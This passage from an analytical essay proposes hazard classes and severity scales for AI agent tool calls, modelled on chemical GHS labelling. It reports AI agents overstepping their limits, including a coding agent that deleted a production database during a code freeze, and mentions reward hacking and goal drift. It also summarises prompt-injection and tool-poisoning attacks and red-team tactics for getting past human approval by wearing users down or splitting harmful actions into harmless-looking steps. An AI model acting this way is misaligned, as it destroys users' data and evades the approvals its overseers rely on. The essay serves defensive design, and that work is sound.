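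A workable definition of a tool's hazard is the worst effect that any argument it accepts can produce. The General Court's literal definition would work badly here, since one could argue that `run_query` destroys nothing "in and of itself" and that every deletion comes from the agent's command. The worst-effect definition also needs stated conditions. When Waghmare and Sufi classify a call, they assume that it succeeds as requested, in a declared environment and for a user with particular permissions, and they exclude malfunctions.

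The sceptic's argument is strongest for general-purpose tools, such as one that runs any command on a computer, because the client can learn little about a particular call from a worst-case label.

### A cautious base label, lowered by narrow rules

Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by starting from a cautious label and allowing specific exceptions:

1. Each tool gets a base label for its broadest effect.
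2. An ordered list of rules gives lower labels to narrower forms of argument. The first rule that matches a call applies.
3. A call with missing or unrecognised arguments keeps the base label, unless a rule explicitly covers that case.
4. The operator can change the label for a particular setting but has to record why. The operator cannot lower the label of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

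Each rule that lowers a hazard label should describe a safe form of the action instead of listing dangerous words. For `run_query`, a rule that lowered the label unless the command contained DELETE or DROP would lower it for `purge_old_orders()`, which contains neither word. A rule that lowered the label only for simple lookups from a named table would leave it unchanged for that command.

Exceptions based on the setting also have conditions. An operator who wants a lower label because files are backed up must declare what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. Before the call runs, the software must confirm that the copy exists; otherwise, the original label applies.

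Like Annex 5, the method classifies first, allows only narrow exceptions, and keeps the warning in doubtful cases. But Annex 5 leaves exceptions to public authorities, while here the operator writes them and also benefits from fewer interruptions. Written reasons let an auditor find careless exceptions, but only after the operator has made them.

Cautious base labels need not put a severe warning on every tool. In the draft registry, 62% of tools are R0 and 21% are R4. There is much less evidence that the lowering rules are safe. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on 58 rules for 40 tools, and all gave the expected label. But they derived the expected labels from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows the rules. They tested actual effects in only nine initial trials, covering two families of rules. In three of those trials, queries to a disposable database left its contents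 unchanged.

The method also leaves general-purpose tools awkward to use. Narrow rules suit routine lookups, but an agent that writes its own SQL will often produce commands that match no rule and so keep the R4 label. Broader rules would cause fewer interruptions but would be more likely to lower the label on a destructive command. Many firms would probably do better with separate reading and writing tools, or a read-only database account, than with a long list of rules.

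It is also unclear which effects of an action should count. An agent can undo a change to a calendar event, but the calendar may already have emailed the guests. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message to outsiders as irreversible when sending it is the purpose of the action. When a notification is incidental, they classify the action by whether the underlying change is recoverable. A reviewer who counted every notification would give many of these actions a higher label. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

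The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) existing hints cannot express rules that lower a tool's hazard classification for certain calls, so a toolmaker cannot mark `run_query` as destructive by default but non-destructive for simple lookups. The MCP interest group's agenda includes whether software should evaluate some annotations at run time, which could make such rules possible.

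## Hazard classes: which kinds of harm to list separately

If a tool's hazard is the worst effect that its arguments can produce, toolmakers need an agreed list of effects to choose from. Each entry in such a list is a hazard class. A usable set of classes should meet three conditions:

1. **One principle.** All the classes sort actions by the same thing, such as what the action changes. "Deletes data" and "follows hidden instructions" do not belong in one list, because deletion is an effect and hidden instructions are a cause.
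2. **No double counting.** No two classes cover the same effect under different names.
3. **A membership test.** Each class has a criterion that a toolmaker can apply to a tool, and other people who apply it should get the same answer.

### How the GHS separates its classes

The GHS mostly sorts chemicals by the harm they do. UNITAR's *Hazard Classification and the Globally Harmonized System* lists 17 physical classes (such as explosives and flammable liquids), 10 health classes (such as acute toxicity and carcinogenicity), and 2 environmental classes.

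One substance can belong to several hazard classes. Methanol is a flammable liquid and is also toxic when swallowed, so its label carries both warnings. The two hazards count separately because methanol can poison someone without catching fire.

If the same fire hazard fell under two classes, it would be counted twice. The GHS prevents some of this double counting by defining gases, liquids and solids so that they don't overlap. UNITAR explains that a gas has a vapour pressure above 300 kPa at 50°C or is completely gaseous at 20°C. A liquid is anything else that melts at 20°C or below, and a solid is whatever remains. No substance can therefore be both a flammable liquid and a flammable solid.

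Elsewhere the GHS needs an explicit rule to prevent double counting. Aerosols and chemicals under pressure present similar hazards, but the two classes differ in the construction, capacity and permitted pressure of the container, and a product can be in only one of them. This rule departs from sorting by effect because it separates products by their containers. Some overlaps are still unresolved. García Couto (2025), in *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work*, lists simultaneous classification in several physical classes and the precedence of hazards among the UN sub-committee's tasks for 2025 and 2026.

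Designers also have to decide how finely to divide the classes. When the sub-committee added global warming to the GHS, it widened the existing class for damage to the ozone layer and renamed it "hazardous to the atmospheric system" instead of creating a new class.

A rule from AI auditing may help decide which harms to list separately. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) splits a risk in two when assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks when auditors would always test them together. For agent actions, the rule would separate deletion from disclosure, because checking that a file still exists does not show who has read it.

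### Lists of attacks and failures

Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that most AI risk taxonomies mix harms with their causes and with the ways they come about. They cite a catalogue that lists "discriminatory outcomes" next to "dataset bias" and "lack of team diversity". The main frameworks for agents mostly list attacks and failures, with any consequences in a separate list.

The best known is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP released it in December 2025, and it is still in its first edition. The definitions below are shortened from Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The last column is an interpretation.

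| Entry | Meaning | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions redirect the agent's goals | Attack |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools unsafely | Failure |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | Attack |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, plugin or update is compromised | Cause |
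| Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent wrote or called runs in an unintended way | Failure |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information biases later actions | Attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak checks let someone fake or alter agents' messages | Cause |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems | Way of spreading |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | Someone abuses a user's trust to get an unsafe approval | Attack |
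| Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or an attacker compromises it, and it acts beyond its scope | Failure |

None of the ten entries is an effect, but the same effects recur across their examples. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, gives an example for each entry. Data leaks out in the examples for goal hijack, tool misuse and supply chain vulnerabilities. Deletion is a possible outcome in those for tool misuse, privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities and rogue agents.

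The entries can also overlap by design. OWASP says cascading failures concern the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin" (quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*). A poisoned memory that misleads a network of agents therefore belongs under two entries, one for how it started and one for how it spread. This overlap is reasonable in a checklist for defenders but less convenient for counting incidents.

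OWASP has a second list of ten agentic risks, in a draft scoring system called AIVSS. This list includes agents whose actions nobody can trace, but has no separate entry for rogue agents or abuse of users' trust.

Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The taxonomy separated security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separated failures unique to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from failures already seen in other AI systems, such as bias. It listed the effects of these failures separately.

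The June 2026 revision added seven failure modes, described in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a third party's component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions.
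- **Computer-use visual attack:** content on a screen carries instructions that people don't notice.
- **Session context contamination:** data planted early in a session biases later steps.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocol, for example by poisoning a tool's description.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules.

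Microsoft made the revision mostly because the technology had changed. Open-source agents had spread quickly, agents that operate screens had gone into production, and researchers had published 99 security vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Microsoft also had a year of results from its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses.

Only the last of the seven additions is an effect, and some of the others overlap. For example, if an MCP server from a public registry has a tool description with hidden instructions that redirect the agent, the incident could count as supply chain compromise, goal hijacking or MCP abuse.

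The networking company Cisco removed a similar overlap from its taxonomy. The first version had separate entries for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* (2026) predicts that five researchers would probably disagree on how to sort the hardest attacks into these two groups. Version 2 puts both under "goal hijacking" and keeps the finer distinctions at a lower level.

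Version 2 also added "agentic autonomy failures", for an agent that goes wrong without an identifiable outside instruction. There are three kinds:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for instance by skipping an approval.
- **Goal drift:** the agent adds unauthorised work or pursues a different goal.
- **Reward hacking:** the agent games the measure of success.

Cisco's boundary works as a membership test only for someone who can find out what prompted the agent. Even with that information, frameworks can classify the same event differently. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. Cisco classifies this as excessive agency, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives it as an example of a rogue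 agent. Neither label records the undisputed fact that the agent deleted data.

### Separating causes from consequences

AgentDoG, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that checks agents' behaviour for safety, classifies each unsafe run of an agent three times, by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Liu, Ren, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDoG* that flat lists wrongly treat "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as the same sort of thing.

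*AgentDoG 1.5*, a May 2026 revision, kept these three dimensions and added entries for OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw.

| Dimension | Examples | Entries in January 2026 | Entries in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Malicious user instruction, corrupted tool feedback | 8 | 15 |
| Failure mode | Unconfirmed action, flawed planning, improper tool use | 11 | 18 |
| Real-world harm | Privacy, financial, physical, reputational | 10 | 11 |

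The new sources included poisoned plugins and malicious text in code repositories. The new failure modes included bypassed approvals and messages sent to the wrong recipient. The only new harm concerned legal compliance and audit records.

This is some evidence that a list of consequences needs less revision than a list of causes, though it comes from one research group, and the harms are broad enough that a new case will usually fit one of them. The pattern still makes sense, because new products create new ways for attackers to get in and for agents to fail, while the things people can lose stay much the same.

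Consequences and agent behaviours are hard to keep separate. Liu and colleagues call unauthorized access a consequence in their introduction and a kind of agent behaviour a page later. It could be either, depending on whether the term describes what the agent did or what the victim suffered.

Their scheme also gives each unsafe run only one primary harm. This simplifies the task for the models that apply the labels, but if a run leaked the payroll and then deleted it, the label would omit one of the two harms. A tool's label should follow the GHS and list every class that applies.

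### Why an attack type cannot label an action

OWASP, Microsoft and Cisco wrote their lists to help people defend systems, so it is no criticism of them that the entries make poor tool labels. A toolmaker might still be tempted to borrow them, since they already exist and are widely known. The argument against doing so has five steps:

1. A toolmaker writes the label before anyone uses the tool, so it can record only what the toolmaker knows at that point.
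2. The toolmaker does not know why an agent will call the tool. An agent might call `delete_file` because the user asked, because a web page contained hidden instructions, or because the model made a mistake. The call and its arguments can be identical in all three cases.
3. One kind of attack can lead to many effects. An attacker who hijacks an agent's goal can make it delete a file, email the payroll or issue a refund, depending on its tools. "Goal hijack" would apply to all of these tools, so it would not help a client decide which calls to interrupt.
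4. Some harm involves no attack. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted the database in July 2025, so a label that listed only attacks would have given no warning.
5. A tool's possible effects depend on its code and the arguments it accepts. The toolmaker can investigate them by running the tool in a disposable environment, and they are the same whatever led to the call.

A flammability label works in the same way. It is equally correct whether a faulty heater or an arsonist starts the fire.

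The one partial exception is tools that expose an agent to attack, such as a web search that returns text written by strangers. This exposure is a property of the tool, and a toolmaker can know it in advance. MCP's open-world hint already loosely covers it. The exposure belongs in a separate field from the effects, because receiving a stranger's text does no damage until the agent acts on it.

### What a list of effects leaves out

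Defenders can reasonably object that an incident's effects are the least useful thing to know about it. Cisco separates agents that drifted on their own from agents pushed by an outside influence, because the two need different controls. If hidden instructions caused a deletion, the firm should restrict what untrusted text can reach the agent. If the agent ignored a code freeze, the firm needs approval steps and narrower permissions. Labeling both incidents "loss of data" doesn't show which remedy the firm needs.

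A taxonomy that lists only effects would also let a firm restore its database and record that nothing had happened. Under Cisco's rules, a verified rollback that fully restores the data may clear the outcome label, but the agent's breach of its authority stays in the audit log.

Red teams also need more than a list of effects, because such a list has no entry for getting past human approval. Microsoft's testers exploited this weakness more consistently than any other. They wore users down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

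These objections are convincing for incident reports and security tests but much less so for tool labels, because a toolmaker has to write the label before anything happens, while investigators can find out the cause afterwards. The obvious arrangement is to use the effect classes in both tool labels and incident reports, and to add the source and the failure to the incident reports, much as AgentDoG does. Someone would then have to maintain two more lists, and AgentDoG's revision suggests that those will need the most work.

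### An illustrative list of effect classes

The six classes below are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. They combine AgentDoG's harms, the outcomes in Sotiropoulos's examples and the security losses that Microsoft distinguishes. They are narrower than AgentDoG's harms, some of which a toolmaker could not test for. For example, whether an email damages a firm's reputation depends on who receives it and what they think of it.

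| Class | Membership test | Test actions in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Can the tool pass information to a person or system that did not have it? | Reading a private file; emailing an outsider |
| Loss of data | Can it remove or overwrite existing information? | Deleting a file |
| Financial transfer | Can it move money or create a debt? | Refunding a payment |
| Change of access | Can it grant or remove a permission or credential? | None |
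| Loss of service | Can it stop or slow a system that people rely on? | None |
| Physical effect | Can it move, heat or otherwise change a physical object? | None |

Only a tool's direct effects count when assigning it to hazard classes. Otherwise almost every tool would belong to every class, since the recipient of an email might respond by sending money or switching off a server.

The list handles the refund and the email better than the MCP hints do. The refund is a financial transfer, so no one has to decide whether adding a line to a ledger is "destructive". The email tool belongs under disclosure because its messages can contain anything the agent has read. But an email can also do harm by making a rash promise, even if it discloses nothing confidential, and the tool's disclosure warning wouldn't cover that.

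The payroll spreadsheet is harder to classify. Reading it is a disclosure if an outside company runs the model, but if the firm runs the model on its own computers, the contents may reach nobody new. The toolmaker can state that the tool returns stored files, but only the operator knows where those files go.

One action can belong to two classes, as methanol does. In Sotiropoulos's example for privilege abuse, an agent makes a private code repository public, which both changes who has access and discloses the code. A simple check for double counting is to ask whether reversing one effect would also reverse the other. The owner can make the repository private again but can't retrieve the copies strangers have already taken. The action therefore has two separate effects and should carry both labels.

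### An agent that creates another agent

Existing frameworks barely cover tools that start a new agent with its own tools and credentials, such as a hypothetical `create_agent`. Sotiropoulos mentions self-replication in the definition of rogue agents, and Microsoft says autonomous agent spawning will require further failure modes.

Creating the agent meets the test for change of access, even though it deletes nothing and moves no money, because it gives a program permissions it did not have. This holds even if the new agent has no more permissions than its creator, because two agents can now use them.

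The label should not also cover everything the new agent might later do. When the new agent deletes a file, the label on its deletion tool should apply. This works only if the new agent runs in a client that checks labels. Otherwise, the user who approved its creation may never see another prompt.

For now, creating a new agent seems to fit adequately under change of access, with a note on the label that the agent can keep running after the session ends. Ordinary scheduled tasks can do this too, so a separate class for "creates an agent" would be too narrow and would describe a mechanism rather than a harm. The argument for a separate class is that a new agent requires a second test method, which is a reason to split under the Eticas rule. A tester can check for a change of access by comparing permissions before and after the call, but would also have to check whether the new agent keeps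 running after its creator stops.

### An agent that fails to act

An agent that monitors a factory's alarms might fail to pass one on. Liu and colleagues include inaction in two of their three dimensions, as a failure mode under "procedural deviation or inaction" and as part of a harm called "functional and opportunity harm". The overlap is understandable, because when an agent does nothing, the failure is hard to distinguish from its result.

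A list of tool effects cannot include inaction, because when the agent makes no call, there is no tool to label. The harm also depends on what the agent was supposed to do, which is a fact about the deployment. The GHS has the same limit. It has no hazard class for products that do not work, even though a disinfectant that fails to kill bacteria may endanger hospital patients.

This leaves out some serious harm, which the operator has to cover by other means, such as a second alarm that sounds if nobody acknowledges the first. But calling a `mute_alarms` tool is an action, so the tool still belongs under loss of service, even if the result in the factory is the same as when an agent fails to act.

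## Severity categories within a class

Deleting a file that stays in a recycle bin for thirty days and deleting the only copy of a contract both count as data loss. A client that treats them alike will interrupt its user too often or too rarely, so each hazard class needs severity categories with cut-offs between them.

### From a measured dose to a category

Acute oral toxicity is the clearest example. A toxicologist estimates a substance's LD50 in milligrams per kilogram of the animal's body weight, and a lower figure means a more toxic substance. The LD50 can take any value, so the GHS divides the range into five categories. The label wording below comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the original text of the CLP Regulation.

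| GHS category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | European Union label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Danger: toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning: harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Category not used |

Grading loses information. Substances with LD50s of 49 and 51 mg/kg are almost equally toxic but fall in different categories, while substances at 51 and 299 mg/kg share category 3. In return, someone reading a drum label only has to learn a handful of categories instead of a continuous scale.

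The cut-offs were negotiated. The United Nations text says that the scheme has five categories to accommodate existing systems, and that the category 1 limits are used mainly in transport. US pesticide regulators set their limits at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg, according to the University of Maryland Extension's *EPA Signal Words According to Toxicity Categories* (2021). A pesticide with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg is therefore in category I under the US scheme and category 2 under the GHS.

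After governments agreed on LD50 cut-offs, laboratory tests changed to match them. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that standardises chemical tests, revised an earlier method in *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), partly because the agreed cut-offs had changed. In another OECD method, laboratories give animals fixed doses of 5, 50, 300 or 2,000 mg/kg, which are the same values as the cut-offs.

Some cut-offs have changed. The European Industrial Gases Association compared the GHS limits for 55 gases with the European Union's and its own, and asked that United Nations experts modify the GHS limits. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on Its Twelfth Session* (2006) records an amendment to the limit for the least toxic category of gases. But the oral limits were the same in the United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009) as in the 2023 edition.

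A severity cut-off for agent actions doesn't have to mark a natural boundary, as long as the parties agree on it and a tester can tell which side of it a case falls on.

### The dispute over Category 5

Category 5 is for substances of fairly low toxicity that could still endanger "vulnerable populations". The European Union adopted only the first four categories, and so did OSHA for American workplaces. A substance with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg can therefore carry a toxicity warning in a country that uses Category 5 but none in the EU or an American workplace.

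The argument for the category is that a dose most people would survive may seriously harm someone frailer. The category also suits older systems that already covered this range, such as the US pesticide scheme.

The main difficulty is getting evidence, because measuring an LD50 between 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg requires giving animals very large doses. The United Nations text discourages such tests on welfare grounds unless the results are very likely to be directly relevant to human health. Classifiers can instead rely on reports of significant effects in people, any animal deaths at doses up to 2,000 mg/kg, or an expert's judgement of clinical signs other than diarrhoea, raised fur and an ungroomed appearance. Two competent experts could disagree about clinical signs much more easily than about whether a measured value is below a numerical cutoff.

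A related dispute is whether an adopter may use only some of the categories. At the 2006 session, several experts said yes, since transport needs only categories 1 to 3 for acute toxicity. Others disagreed, fearing inconsistent use of the GHS within sectors. The United Nations sub-committee agreed on guidance only after a long discussion.

The lowest category was likely to be disputed, because its lower limit determines whether a product gets any warning. Agent taxonomies have the same problem when an agent reads a private file, which could count as the mildest grade of harm or as no harm.

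### Why category numbers do not compare across classes

A GHS category number ranks substances within one class only.

| Class | What category 2 means |
|---|---|
| Acute oral toxicity | An LD50 over 5 and up to 50 mg/kg, "fatal if swallowed" |
| Flammable liquids | A flash point below 23°C and a boiling point above 35°C, as for ethanol |
| Eye damage and irritation | Effects that fully reverse, normally within 21 days |

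Category numbers are not meant to be comparable across hazard classes, because each class has its own measurement and its own number of categories. A category 2 poison can kill, for example, while the effects of a category 2 eye irritant clear up.

Rule writers have to allow for the same category number meaning different severity in different hazard classes. A 2023 negotiating text from the Council of the European Union barred certain products from refill stations, where a product goes into a reusable package. The ban covered acute toxicity categories 1 to 4, but only category 1 for skin corrosion and irritation. A single cutoff of "category 2 or worse" for both classes would have banned products that cause temporary skin irritation and allowed ones labelled "toxic if swallowed".

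Three severity scales for agent actions appeared in 2026, and each ranks all kinds of harm together. They give higher numbers to worse actions, while the GHS gives lower numbers to worse hazards, so a toolmaker who confused the two conventions would reverse the severity ratings.

### R0 to R4: can the agent undo it?

Waghmare and Sufi order actions by how completely someone can undo them. They judge this from the position of the "principal", the actor whose existing permissions the call uses.

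| Class | Criterion |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | No change to anything outside the agent, within a declared boundary |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost |
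| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for |

R1 is a strict standard. An action that changes a database is not R1 if only an administrator can write the old values back, even if an audit log holds all of them.

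The scale mostly measures degree of harm, but its top levels also depend on the kind of harm. R3 covers all changes of access, even though an agent might be able to withdraw a permission seconds after granting it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines two different things. Any message intended for outsiders is R4, whether it contains payroll data or a simple thank-you.

Only about 16% of the tools in the two researchers' draft registry have the middle grades R1, R2 or R3, which a yes-or-no hint cannot express. That share could change, because when one of the researchers later rated a sample with AI assistance, only about half of the ratings matched the draft.

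### L0 to L6: how far did the attack get?

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026) grades what an agent did after reading an attacker's hidden instructions. The usual measure, the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, counts a stray note in the user's own folder the same as a leaked document.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | The agent refuses, or does only what the user asked |
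| L1 | A control blocked a harmful attempt | A defence has removed the tool the agent tries to call |
| L2 | Reversible action affecting only the user | Creating a draft |
| L3 | Irreversible action affecting only the user | Deleting a file from a drive with no restore function |
| L4 | The effect reached another party, an external address or shared state | Emailing the attacker's message to an outsider |
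| L5 | The action expanded someone's privileges | Sharing a file, which gives another person standing access |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity | Sending data out, then deleting the sent message |

A program grades each completed action by applying fixed rules in order. An action that expanded privileges is L5. Otherwise, an action that reached someone else is L4. Any other action is L3 or L2, depending on whether the environment has an operation that restores the earlier state. The run gets the level of its worst action, or L6 if the actions escalated. The program counts an action only if it advances the attacker's goal, so an email that the user requested stays at L0.

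The extra detail can change the verdict on a defence. When Owiredu-Ashley removed dangerous tools from GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo's simulated office, the benchmark's attack-success rate fell from 40% to zero, but in one of the 55 runs the agent still reached the attacker's address by inviting it to a calendar event. A second defence, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. The calendar leak is a real finding whatever the sample size, but the rise from one to three could easily be chance.

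However, the scale uses several different criteria for severity. L1 means that a control worked, L2 and L3 differ in reversibility, L4 depends on who was affected, L5 is a kind of harm, and L6 is a property of a sequence of steps. When three leading language models graded the same runs from plain descriptions, all three rated every L6 run L4, the level of its worst single step.

The order of the questions also produces odd rankings. An attack that makes the agent invite a stranger to lunch is rated L4, while one that makes it delete the user's only copy of a doctoral thesis is rated L3, though most users would consider the deletion worse.

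### A1 to A12: what is the agent allowed to do?

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes twelve action classes for banks and other financial firms. It is a working draft from a group that includes the industry consortium MLCommons and a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. The group describes the classes as graded by reversibility and consequence.

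| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer-record updates | Reversible |
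| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
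| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant them credentials | Amplifying |

Most of these are kinds of action, which the numbering ranks. The ranking does not strictly follow reversibility, since A7 is "hard to reverse" while A8, the next level up, is "partially reversible". A bank that allowed everything up to A7 would let an agent write to customers but stop it from blocking a stolen card, even though the bank could unblock the card later.

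This causes few problems in the draft itself, because Hsu and colleagues ask each firm to list the classes it permits and prohibits, and those lists don't depend on the order. They also record data sensitivity separately, because a read-only agent with access to confidential records is riskier than its A1 label suggests. The order would matter if a software vendor turned it into a slider.

### The four test actions on each scale

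The next table applies the published criteria to the test actions. For the L scale, it assumes that an attacker caused the action.

| Action | R scale | L scale | A scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file | R0 | L0 | A1 |
| Deleting a file | R1 to R4, depending on backups | L2 if the user can restore it, otherwise L3 | No clear class; nearest is A5 |
| Emailing an outsider | R4 | L4 | A7 |
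| Refunding a payment | R2 or R3 | L4 | A9, or A8 if the firm can cancel it |

The payroll spreadsheet gets the lowest grade on all three scales because they, like the MCP hints, don't cover confidentiality. This is partly a choice of scope for Hsu and colleagues, who exclude leaks caused by security flaws.

Deletion can fall almost anywhere on the R scale, because its grade depends on whether a copy exists and who can restore it. The financial classes have no obvious place for deletion. The closest class, writing to internal records, is marked "reversible", which may be wrong.

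The refund is hard to grade, but R3 seems the better fit because recovery depends on the customer's agreement. R2 is arguable if the firm accepts the amount as a known, limited loss.

### Testing whether "undo" works

An R1 label means that the principal can restore the previous state, and a tester can check whether this is true. Waghmare and Sufi did this for files, the version-control system Git, the database SQLite and browser tabs.

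An agent edited a text file after the software had saved a copy. In some trials, someone else then edited the file too. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the text, and the results were the same for all four versions.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
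| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | No change; left for a person |

When the software could not save a copy beforehand, it treated the edit as R4 and withheld it.

A Git commit records a set of changes in a project's history. The draft registry labels the commit tool R1 because a soft reset undoes it. The reset worked for ordinary commits. But if the user had been partway through merging two lines of work, it restored the files and the history but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. The user would see the right files and could finish the merge incorrectly.

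If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back by one in Git also removed the wrong commit from the branch: the colleague's instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

The registry rates creating a table in SQLite as R2, and the experiment supports that rating. Deleting the new table usually returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table had numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. This leftover table is harmless to most users, but small differences like it separate R2 from R1. Deleting the new table also erased any row that someone had added to it.

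**Browser tabs.** The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and used the browser's own function to reopen it.

| How the page kept the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box, page saved every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Text box, page saved only the first edit | Recovered | Recovered | First edit only |
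| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Opening the page from its address instead of reopening the tab lost every draft that the page had not saved itself. The registry labels every tab closure R3, which is too severe for some of these cases and possibly too mild for others. The comparison between browsers is less certain because the researchers automated Chromium and Firefox but operated Safari through its desktop menus.

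The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, with only two to four sample texts for each. The cases can show that an exception exists, but not how often users would run into it.

### Restoring the past can destroy later work

In both the file and SQLite trials, the undo returned the file or database to its exact original state, but a colleague's work was lost. A test that compared the states before and after would still have passed.

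Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check both whether the agent's mistake has gone and whether legitimate later changes have survived. A guard that refuses to undo when it finds later changes fails the first check because it preserves those changes and leaves the mistake in place. This is often the right outcome, since the problem then goes to a person who can ask the colleague who made the changes.

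Reversibility also depends on time. An edit to a shared document may be R1 when the client approves it but not an hour later, after someone has built on it. The R1 criterion excludes changes that an outsider has observed, but a colleague in the same shared folder may not count as one. For shared files, the label would be more accurate with the qualifier "restorable until someone else edits the file".

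### Reversible does not mean mild

Even a perfect measure of reversibility would leave out how bad the harm is. Four actions at a medium-sized firm show the difference.

| | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Renaming a draft document | Moving $5 million out of the payroll account into another of the firm's accounts on the eve of payday |
| **Impossible to reverse** | Emailing "thanks" to a supplier | Emailing the payroll to a stranger |

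The firm can reverse the $5 million transfer with a second transfer, but if nobody notices the first until payday, hundreds of people go unpaid. The R scale would still rank the transfer below the thank-you note. A client that asked for approval only at R4 would therefore ask the user before sending the note but not before transferring the money.

Waghmare and Sufi state explicitly that their classes do not replace a measure of severity, but a vendor that needs one number for a permission setting will be tempted to treat R4 as "worst".

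Reversibility works better as a grade inside a single class. The GHS uses it to separate serious eye damage from eye irritation, which is reasonable because both categories concern the same organ and kind of injury. Similarly, within loss of data, a recoverable deletion is milder than a permanent one, other things being equal. Reversibility can't grade disclosures, however, because nobody can undo them.

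### What could replace the dose

If each class needs its own measure, the obvious candidates for agent actions are money, the number of people affected and recovery time.

**Money** suits financial transfers because it is already a number and the client can usually read it from the arguments. The tool's own label is a problem, because a refund tool that accepts any amount belongs in the top category wherever the cut-offs are. A payment service can change this by enforcing a limit, such as refusing refunds above $100. The limit is then a property of the tool, and a tester can check it by requesting $101. The service should also limit the total over a period such as a day, or the agent could issue a thousand small refunds. Hsu and colleagues include caps on the size and speed of transactions in their catalogue of controls.

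How much $100 matters to a particular firm or person is a question of risk, and the operator can consider it when deciding which categories need approval.

**The number of people** is an ambiguous measure of a disclosure's severity, because it could mean the people who receive the data or the people the data describes. An email with the payroll attached may have one recipient but expose the pay of 4,000 employees. The client can count the addresses in a message, though one may be a mailing list. It can't count the people described in an attachment without opening it. The count also ignores sensitivity. One person's medical diagnosis may matter more than a thousand newsletter subscriptions.

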